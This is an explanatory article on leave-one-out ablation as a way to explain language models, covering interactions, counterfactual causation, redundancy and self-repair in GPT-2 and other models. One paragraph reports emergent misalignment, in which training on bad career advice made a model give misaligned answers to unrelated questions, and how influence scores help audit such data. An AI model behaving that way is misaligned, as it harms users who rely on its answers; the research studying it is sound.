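# Leave-one-out reasoning and its failures when explaining what a model learned

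## What does it mean to explain a model by leaving one thing out?

To explain a machine-learning model's behaviour with leave-one-out reasoning, an investigator removes one item, keeps everything else, measures how the behaviour changes, and attributes that change to the missing item. The item may be an example the model learned from, an internal component, or a part of the input.

The idea is older than modern AI. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", a nineteenth-century rule that if an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is at least part of the cause. In statistics, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the removal of single data points to Cook and Weisberg, who called it "case deletion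 diagnostics" in 1982. Statisticians at the time worried that one outlier could shift a whole regression line.

Researchers now also apply leave-one-out reasoning to large language models. Nobody writes the rules that such a model follows. Training sets its parameters, often billions of numbers, and it is hard to tell from them why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers in AI safety want to know which parts of a model produce a behaviour, whether a model has lost knowledge that its developer tried to delete, and which training examples made it misbehave. The obvious experiment is to remove one part or training example and see how the model's behaviour changes.

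### The leave-one-out effect

Let D be the full collection of items, and write v(S) for the model's measured behaviour when only the items in a subset S remain. Mathematicians call v a set function: it assigns one number to every possible subset. The leave-one-out effect of item i is

v(D) − v(D∖{i}),

the behaviour with everything present minus the behaviour with everything present except i. If the effect is positive, the measure falls when i goes. If it is negative, the measure rises.

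Covert and colleagues surveyed 26 methods that explain models by removing input features, and found that three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize that behaviour across subsets of features in a readable form. Leave-one-out settles only the last choice, and the other two can change the result completely. For example, a medical model might wrongly predict a disease partly because of the patient's age. Removing age would lower the predicted probability of disease and bring the prediction closer to the truth, so age has a positive effect on the probability but a negative effect on accuracy.

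Leave-one-out is attractive because it needs few measurements. Twenty items have 1,048,576 subsets, but an investigator can compute all twenty leave-one-out effects from 21 measurements, one with everything in place and one with each item removed. Most of the other summary methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues need, at least in principle, a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of features.

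### Training examples, components and input features

Each of the three kinds of item has its own research community. Explainable AI studies input features, data-centric AI studies training examples, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the inner workings of a network, studies components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the three fields differ mainly in perspective and share their techniques. It groups methods by technique, putting retraining without one example in the same category as greying out a patch of an image and cutting a connection inside a network. The paper grants that methods within a field are easier to compare when the fields are treated separately. For leave-one-out reasoning, though, the unified view is more useful, because a problem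 with the subtraction v(D) − v(D∖{i}) affects all three fields, even though they physically remove items in different ways.

To measure the effect of leaving out a training example, an investigator trains one model on the full dataset and another on the dataset without that example, then compares their answers to a test question. The remaining data and the training procedure stay the same, but any of the second model's parameters may differ from the first's.

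The test question can even be the removed example itself. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model trained on the example predicts its label, minus the same probability for models trained without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high because a model can fit the odd label if the photograph is in its training data, but would never predict it otherwise.

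Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd count n + 1 training runs for n examples, assuming that training is deterministic. In practice, two runs on identical data differ because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. The investigator has to average over repeated runs, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. Most work on training data attribution, which estimates how training examples affected a trained model, therefore relies on approximations.

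Most current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Two kinds of component make these additions. Attention heads bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and each head computes weights that set how much each earlier position counts. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

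Components only add to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum with one term per component, apart from a final rescaling. Removing one component can also change the terms of later ones, because a later head computes its addition from a stream that already contains the earlier additions.

The usual measure of behaviour in this work is the logit difference. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", so they subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as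 probable as "John".

The subtraction cancels anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as a component that makes any name more likely to come next. The result reflects only what favors one name over the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it can reveal components that push against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues found two heads that do so.

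Researchers remove a component by ablating it, which means running the model as usual but replacing the component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. The choice of replacement can change the result. The parameters stay fixed, but later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream, so the measured effect includes those downstream changes. If ablating one head lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to 2.56, that head's leave-one-out effect would be 1.

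An investigator can remove an input feature with or without retraining the model. Without retraining, they can delete a word from a prompt, cover part of an image with a grey square, or average the model's prediction over the values that the missing feature might have taken. The alternative is to train a new model that never had the feature. If the feature is a patient's age, the first approach measures how much this particular model uses it. Retraining measures how much worse a model does when it is trained without age and can make more use of the other columns.

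### From an effect to an explanation

A leave-one-out effect is only a number. To turn it into an explanation, people commonly draw one of three conclusions:

- an item with no effect plays no role in the behaviour;
- an item with a large effect is where the model holds the behaviour;
- the separate effects of several items add up to the effect of removing them all.

All three are at work in alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make models behave as their developers intend.

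It is close to standard practice to infer that something plays no role if removing it has no effect. If deleting an input token leaves the probability of the output unchanged, Ferrando and colleagues write, "we conclude that the i-th token has no influence". Researchers use the same inference to search for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the model's output, replacing the value at one connection at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt in which the task is absent. After each replacement, it measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the intact model. If the replacement increases that distance by less than a set threshold,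 ACDC permanently removes the connection. Each step is therefore a leave-one-out test on the connections that remain after earlier removals.

GPT-2 small has to continue prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, which is good evidence that those connections matter. It is weaker evidence that the discarded connections don't matter, because the earlier researchers, like ACDC, relied on patching experiments. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses the same rule to prune connections.

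Research on unlearning adds the idea that a large effect from removing something shows where the model stores information. Unlearning methods try to remove, for example, one person's data or knowledge useful for building weapons from a trained model. The developer supplies a forget set, the training examples to remove, and the classical standard of success is a model retrained without them. Comparing the original model with the retrained one is a leave-one-out comparison, with the whole forget set as the one item. If the retrained model fails on questions that the original could answer, it is natural to conclude that the forget set contained the knowledge and that removing the set removed it.

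The comparison supports a narrower claim because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, retraining removes only the additional knowledge the model gained from those examples. The model keeps whatever it can learn from the remaining data. They propose calling this "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for removing the entire concept or behaviour that the examples represent. A person who invokes a legal right to have their data deleted needs untraining. For dangerous knowledge, untraining is enough only if the forget set contains every relevant example.

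Audits of training data depend on adding up the effects of individual examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. After they trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. They then scored every example with an influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of removing training examples without retraining, and trained again without the top-scoring 20%. The rate fell to about 40%, whereas removing a random 20% barely changed it. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses the same process of ranking, filtering and retraining on datasets that are half benign and half misaligned.

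The comparison with random removal shows that the scores are informative and the ranking is useful. But the audit picks 1,180 examples by their separate scores, which is a sound way to choose a group only to the extent that the members' effects add up. The five-point drop is the joint effect of the whole group, so it does not show whether the individual scores sum to anything close to that. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing items one at a time overlooks interactions, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) present algorithms that search for interactions among input features, training examples and attention heads.

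### Effect and contribution

A leave-one-out test measures exactly what would change if only one item were removed. The result holds for the chosen measure, inputs and method of removal. Sometimes this is all an investigator needs to know, as when an engineer wants to delete one attention head to save computation.

Someone who wants an explanation is usually asking a different question, namely what the item contributed to the behaviour the model actually shows. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw a related distinction for components. Corrupting a component in a working run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, follows the philosopher David Lewis in noting that an event is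 a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, but that an event can be a cause without passing this test. In the classic example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. If either of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so each throw has a leave-one-out effect of zero, though it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

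We can see where the information is lost by comparing the set function v for Suzy and Billy's bottle with v for a bottle that was already broken before anyone threw. In both cases, v is 1 if the bottle ends up broken and 0 if it does not.

| Who throws | Bottle intact beforehand | Bottle already broken |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy only | 1 | 1 |
| Billy only | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1 |

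In the first case either rock is enough to break the bottle, and in the second the rocks do nothing, but the leave-one-out effects are identical because they depend only on the top three rows. Mueller acknowledges that components of a neural network often each add a measurable share to an effect, so that removing one produces a measurable change. Whether they do so for a given behaviour depends on values of v that the leave-one-out test does not measure. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, computing every leave-one-out effect requires measuring 145 of about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets.

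## When does a leave-one-out answer mislead?

A leave-one-out answer misleads when the effect of removing one part depends on which other parts are still there. This can happen with just two parts. In the four systems below, a and b equal 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is missing. Each effect is the drop in the behaviour v after a removal.

| System | Behaviour v | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Interaction |
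|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | 1 if a or b is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 if a and b are both present | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Counterweight | 3a − 2ab | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column gives the pairwise interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. It is zero only for the sum, where adding the separate effects correctly predicts the effect of removing both parts. The parts of the OR system are redundant. Either one is enough, so both separate effects are zero even though the joint effect is 1. In the AND system, the parts are complementary, and each appears to account for the whole behaviour, so adding their separate effects counts the same effect twice. The sum and the AND system have identical separate effects, so measuring those effects more carefully would not distinguish the two systems.

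In the counterweight system, part a alone would push the behaviour, v, to 3, but part b holds it down to 1. Part b has no effect without a, so removing a alone lowers v from 1 to 0. Removing b alone raises v from 1 to 3. Adding these two changes predicts that removing both parts will raise v by 1, but it actually lowers v by 1.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions among the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses on the "Mary and John" sentences. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to steer the model away from "John". All 36 pairs with one head from each group had a negative interaction, as in the AND system. The counterweight pattern also appeared. Ablating each of the two heads that push against the right name raised the logit difference, by 1.25 and 0.83 respectively. These increases were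 only half as large when one of the steering heads was already ablated.

Whether a large group of heads helps the model can also depend on what else is running. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is running, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

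### More than two parts

For larger groups, let E(M) = v(D) − v(D∖M) be the effect of removing all the items in M together. The interaction of a group T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|A|) E(A), summed over every subset A of T.

For a single item this is just its leave-one-out effect, and for a pair it is the formula from the table. For three items it is the joint effect, minus the effects of the three pairs, plus the three single effects. The joint effect of any group is then exactly the sum of the interactions inside it:

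E(M) = Σ I(T), summed over every non-empty subset T of M.

Mathematicians call this a Möbius decomposition, and it holds regardless of how the model works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the logits of language models, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the same formula for ablations that swap in values from another prompt.

Leave-one-out effects therefore add up correctly for every group only if all interactions among two or more items are zero. For a particular group, the sum can also be right by luck, because positive and negative interactions cancel. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023) recommend a quick check, which is to ablate a set of heads together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. A mismatch proves that the heads interact, though not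 which ones. They also point out that an investigator who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero.

Testing every pair may not be enough. Suppose any one of three parts is sufficient for a behaviour. Removing one or two parts changes nothing, so the single effects and pairwise interactions are all zero. The behaviour stops only when all three are removed, so the three-way interaction is 1 and accounts for the whole behaviour. With ten interchangeable parts, the ten-way interaction would account for it. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 triples. In general, n items have 2ⁿ subsets, and an exact account may require testing all of them.

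Some papers build the decomposition by adding parts to an empty system instead of removing them from the full one. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) defines the "dividend" of a group as the part of v that its members create jointly and no smaller group of them creates. In two-part systems this reverses the sign of the interaction, so OR gets −1 and AND gets 1. Readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses.

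Dividends do show what a leave-one-out effect is made of. By an identity in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025), an item's leave-one-out effect is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains it. In the OR system, part a contributes 1 on its own and −1 through its overlap with b, which gives zero. In the AND system neither part contributes anything on its own, and their single shared dividend of 1 turns up in both effects. (The Shapley value splits each shared dividend equally among the group's members.)

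### Causes that fail the but-for test

Philosophers ran into the same problem long before machine learning researchers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces David Lewis's test, whether the effect would have happened without the cause, back to David Hume in 1748. Lewis built a full theory on the test in 1973 and called the relation it detects causal dependence. The test is commonly called the but-for test, and a leave-one-out experiment with a yes-or-no outcome is one way to run it.

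The case where Suzy and Billy hit the bottle at the same moment has the same structure as the OR system. Philosophers call this overdetermination, when several causes are each sufficient and none stops another from acting. Lewis set such cases aside because people have no firm view about whether each throw broke the bottle.

People have a firm view about preemption, where one cause forestalls another. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses nerve. The trainee's shot plainly killed the victim, but it fails the but-for test because the victim would have died without it.

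Preemption also exposes a limit of the set function v. The victim dies if the trainee, the supervisor, or both are in place, and survives if neither is, so v has the same four values as when two assassins fire together. Even someone who had tested every subset would have to examine the events that led to the death to learn that the trainee did the killing and the supervisor did nothing.

Lewis did look at the events in between, and counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them. The bullet's flight depends on the trainee's shot, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because the supervisor has already held back by the time the bullet is in the air. But Suzy's throw fails this test if her rock arrives a moment before Billy's, because at every stage Billy's rock is on its way and would have broken the bottle anyway.

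Chains of counterfactual dependence also count some events as causes that don't seem to be. In an example that Hitchcock credits to Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, because C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Lewis accepted the consequence and insisted that the boulder did cause the hiker's survival.

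Hitchcock rejects that conclusion and tests the trainee's shot while holding fixed the fact that the supervisor did not fire. If neither had fired, the victim would have lived. No comparable test makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival, because a hiker who ducks when no boulder is coming also survives.

Joseph Halpern generalizes this move in his later definition of causation and calls whatever is held fixed a "witness". *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit but is turned away by a lender for being a woman before her credit is checked. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because she would then fail the credit check, so a plain leave-one-out test would find no discrimination. If we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail the check, changing her gender does get her the loan.

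Hall concludes in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers both dependence, which the but-for test measures, and production, in which one event helps to bring about another. The trainee's shot produced the death, although the death did not depend on it. A leave-one-out test measures dependence, but people who ask which part of a model is responsible for an answer often want to know about production.

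In the boulder example, removing only the boulder has no effect, removing only the ducking is fatal, and removing both has no effect. A component that only cancels an error introduced by another component would give the same pattern of results. It would look essential in a leave-one-out test, though the model could do without the pair.

### The argument applied to neural networks

Mueller argued in 2024 that these puzzles, which are rare in daily life, should be common in neural networks. All the neurons in a layer act at once, and some of them probably have similar effects on later layers. Researchers can often delete many of a model's parameters, or train a much smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance, which suggests that networks are highly redundant.

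A leave-one-out answer can mislead when a later component saturates, meaning that it responds strongly to its first input and hardly at all to further input. Take a component whose output follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = −3 when two earlier neurons are silent, and let each neuron add 6 to x when active. The output is 0.05 with neither neuron active, 0.95 with one, and 0.9999 with both. When both are active, ablating either one lowers the output by only about 0.05, while ablating both lowers it by 0.95. The two neurons need not detect the same thing. Mueller imagines one that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names.

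Mueller thinks overdetermination is harder to find than preemption. In preemption, an investigator who has found the primary component can ablate it and see whether anything else starts to matter. If two components fully compensate for each other, ablating either one alone has no effect, so there is no obvious place to begin.

Leave-one-out can also miss a component because dependence is not transitive. The final output may depend on an intermediate result, and that result on an earlier component, yet removing the component may have no measurable effect on the output. Dependence carries through reliably only if information from the earlier component has to pass through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream at the end of a layer. A single neuron is rarely a bottleneck.

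Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small open language model. Earlier researchers had mapped how it continues numbered lists and found a feature in a late layer that promotes the next item. Nothing in their circuit led into that feature, because they kept only what affected the final answer. Mueller reran their method, measuring effects on that feature's activity instead of on the final answer. The new circuit contained features for specific numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. But if an investigator keeps all such local causes, the circuit soon becomes too large to read.

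### How well does the argument hold up?

Mueller considers two objections and concedes two further points, and the evidence since 2024 bears on all of them.

**Networks are continuous.** A rock either breaks a bottle or doesn't, but a component can contribute a little, and removing it then has a small effect. Mueller replies that saturation makes these effects small when several components contribute to the same output, and that researchers usually discard effects below some threshold. In the logistic example, a threshold of 0.1 would discard both neurons. Nudging a neuron slightly instead of ablating it would be worse, because the intact model is on the flattest part of the curve.

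*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports what looks like a real case of a misleading leave-one-out result. Ablating one unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread the distinction over many units, and recommends removing the feature from all of them at once. Because a model's output varies continuously, removing one of several units that share a function can have a small effect. But removing a unit that hardly matters can have an equally small effect, so the size of the effect alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

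Mueller warns that leave-one-out methods may not miss causes at random, which matters even if researchers should perhaps accept some omissions because nobody can test every combination. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these methods will systematically hide those kinds. This is a reasonable worry, but Mueller gives no evidence about which kinds they would be. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a more concrete problem. When several connections are each dispensable, a search that prunes one at a time has to keep some and drop others, and small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps. The researcher may end up with two different-looking circuits for the same computation.

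The most serious challenge to the argument against leave-one-out is that effects in networks may be mostly additive. Mueller concedes that components often each add a measurable share, and leave-one-out gets additive effects right.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether single-neuron effects add up in small language models by measuring all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For example, the models answered "Scar" to the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Overwriting the neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is shifted the answer to "Simba". Yavuz measured each subset's effect on the logit difference, which is the right answer's lead. Across ten or eleven such questions in each of three models, a scaled sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90%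 of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above the noise threshold. Subsets had about 20% less effect than the plain sum predicted.

That is good support for the additive view, but Yavuz's selection method probably excluded neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz chose six of the twelve neurons for their large individual effects and the other six by a gradient estimate of those effects.

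Additivity also depends on the measure. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 and overwriting any one of four neurons cuts the lead by 1.1. These effects add up, so overwriting two neurons cuts the lead by 2.2. But if we measure whether the answer changes, overwriting one neuron has no effect, while overwriting any two changes it. Similarly, in Qwen3-1.7B, one of Yavuz's models, no subset of fewer than four neurons changed the answer to the Lion King question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group could change the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Such pairs were more common when the model's lead was small to begin with, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small lead after seeing some of the results.

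Additivity doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. In a separate experiment on capital cities, the effects of 12 neurons added up almost perfectly, and setting the neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

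Effects are less additive in other models, such as Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that ablating two Geneformer features from the same biological pathway had 74% of the effect predicted by adding their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. The paper calls this redundancy because each further feature adds little. In the table above, though, a joint effect smaller than the sum indicates an AND, while redundancy makes the joint effect larger than the sum.

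Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain part of the variation by studying the interaction between one component and everything that runs alongside it. The size of this interaction is limited by how far the replacement prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything else, and how sharply the rest of the network curves in between. If the original and replacement prompts barely differ, effects will look additive. To test this, they ranked heads once by removing each from a working run and once by restoring each to a corrupted run. With no interaction, the two rankings would be identical. For a grammar task in GPT-2 small where the prompts differed by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the "Mary and John" task with a replacement prompt in which no name repeats, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A finding that effects are additive may therefore depend as much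 on the chosen prompts as on the model.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had shown overdetermination among the components of a large language model, though researchers had already found preemption. Input features clearly can overdetermine an output. As MacLeod and colleagues observe, a classifier will still label a long French sentence French if any one of its words is swapped for an English one. For components, the studies above add some evidence but don't settle the question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says only that its redundant pathways resemble overdetermination, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic* studied an unusual architecture, and Yavuz's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. In practice, though, leave-one-out can mislead even when single effects aren't exactly zero, if they fall below the threshold at which an investigator stops looking.

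### A perfect backup hides the part it replaces

Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, ablation finds the primary component and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup only partly replaces the primary, because ablating the primary then loses some of the behaviour. If the backup replaces the primary completely, the total effect misses both components, because ablating the primary doesn't change the output, just as the victim dies whether or not the trainee fires.

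Gong and colleagues prove that a backup of this kind can be indistinguishable from a part that does nothing. Let q be 1 while the primary component is present and 0 once it is gone. Let b be the activity of a backup and n the activity of an irrelevant component, each 1 in the intact model and 0 when ablated. Suppose the model's logits are a fixed baseline plus some push towards the right answer, multiplied by

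q + (1 − q)b.

The irrelevant component, n, doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of the backup, b. Ablating either component alone therefore changes nothing. The output's rate of change is 1 − q, or 0, with respect to b, and also 0 with respect to n. Both components have an activity of 1, so any score calculated from a component's activity, rate of change and single-ablation effect must rate them equally.

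Removing the primary sets q to 0, so the expression becomes b, which is still 1, and the output stays the same. Ablating the backup as well takes the expression to 0 and removes the push, while ablating the irrelevant component instead still does nothing.

The expression expands to q + b − qb, the formula for the OR system. It is symmetric in q and b, so nothing in it distinguishes the primary. In the intact model, the primary's ablation effect and rate of change are also zero.

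The proof shows that such a case is possible, but not how often it occurs. It also covers only those three kinds of measurement. Someone who read the model's weights could see that the irrelevant component isn't connected to the output.

Retesting the components after a removal also works. Gong and colleagues show that removing a set S of components changes another component's effect by the sum of its interactions, of every order, with members of S. Measuring that effect once before the removal and once after gives this total. But the investigator has to choose S first, and a primary component with a perfect backup scores zero in a leave-one-out scan, so the scan gives the investigator no reason to include it.

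## Why do language models keep working when an important component is removed?

Wang and colleagues first documented backup components in a language model while studying how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They call this task indirect object identification. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the name that is left.

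Three "name-mover" heads perform the last step. At the end of the prompt, they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two heads that push against the right answer are "negative name-movers", which attend to a name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes, which training penalizes heavily.

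To check that they had found every name-mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. When they repeated their search in the ablated model, they found other heads now writing the right name to the output. They picked the eight with the most direct influence and called them backup name-movers. These heads do different things in the intact model. Four act much like name-movers, two copy both names equally, one copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

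Gong and colleagues found the same pattern with their own prompts, on which the right name leads by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name-movers lowers that lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, so the two groups are partly redundant. This resembles preemption, in which a backup cause would have produced the outcome anyway, except that here the backups already directly contribute 0.57 logits to the lead in the intact model. Their contribution rises to 1.68 once the name-movers are gone.

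### Direct and total effects

A component can affect the answer by adding to the final logits itself or by changing what later components compute. The total effect of an ablation, which is the leave-one-out effect, includes both routes. The direct effect is the change we would see if only the component's own addition disappeared and every other component's output stayed as it was in the intact run. Since the logits are a sum, an investigator can calculate the direct effect without ablating anything, by converting the component's output into logits using the intact run's rescaling factor.

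In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by swapping in its output from other prompts. Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, so they expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, but total effects were smaller for most prompts and layers. The two were also only weakly correlated, except in the last few layers, which have few or no layers after them.

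The gap came from later layers changing their outputs. Researchers now call this self-repair. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the right answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Late MLP layers, by contrast, lowered the logit of the top prediction in the intact model and lowered it by less after an ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention response mattered more after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the repair came from the MLPs.

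McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that ablation can have the same total effect under self-repair as under what they call erasure. Suppose a component adds x to the output, and x equals the input u unless someone ablates it to 0. In erasure, a later component always adds −x, so the output is 0 with or without the ablation. In self-repair, the later component adds u only when x is ablated, so the output is u either way. The total effect is zero in both cases, even though the first component normally supplies the whole output in self-repair and has its contribution cancelled in erasure.

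It's not obvious why training would make a model robust to ablations, which never happen in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favours models that still work without them. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensated for removed components, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would also favour robustness, but they describe this as conjecture.

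### How much do models repair?

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several sizes and families. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

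Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was almost useless for predicting the effect of ablating the head on that token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

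One is normalization. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Let S be the divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. If no later component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

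(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) − (S/S′) × (the head's direct effect),

assuming that the ablation removes the whole direct effect. Say the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect, and no other component has done anything.

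Rushing and Nanda isolated this mechanism by ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model where only normalization follows those heads. For one such head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and every time when they replaced it with zeros. Across models, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat that figure as a rough guide because the ratio of repair to direct effect often takes extreme values, which they had to cap.

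The other mechanism is "anti-erasure". Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the earlier component removes both the 1 and the subtraction it triggered, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons differ between prompts, so an investigator can't list them in advance. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

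Attention heads can also compensate for a removed component. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identified heads that lower the logit of whatever the model is already about to predict, and linked them to the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. One of these heads is a negative name-mover. When the name-movers are removed, the prediction of "Mary" reaching this head is weaker, so the head subtracts less from the logit for "Mary".

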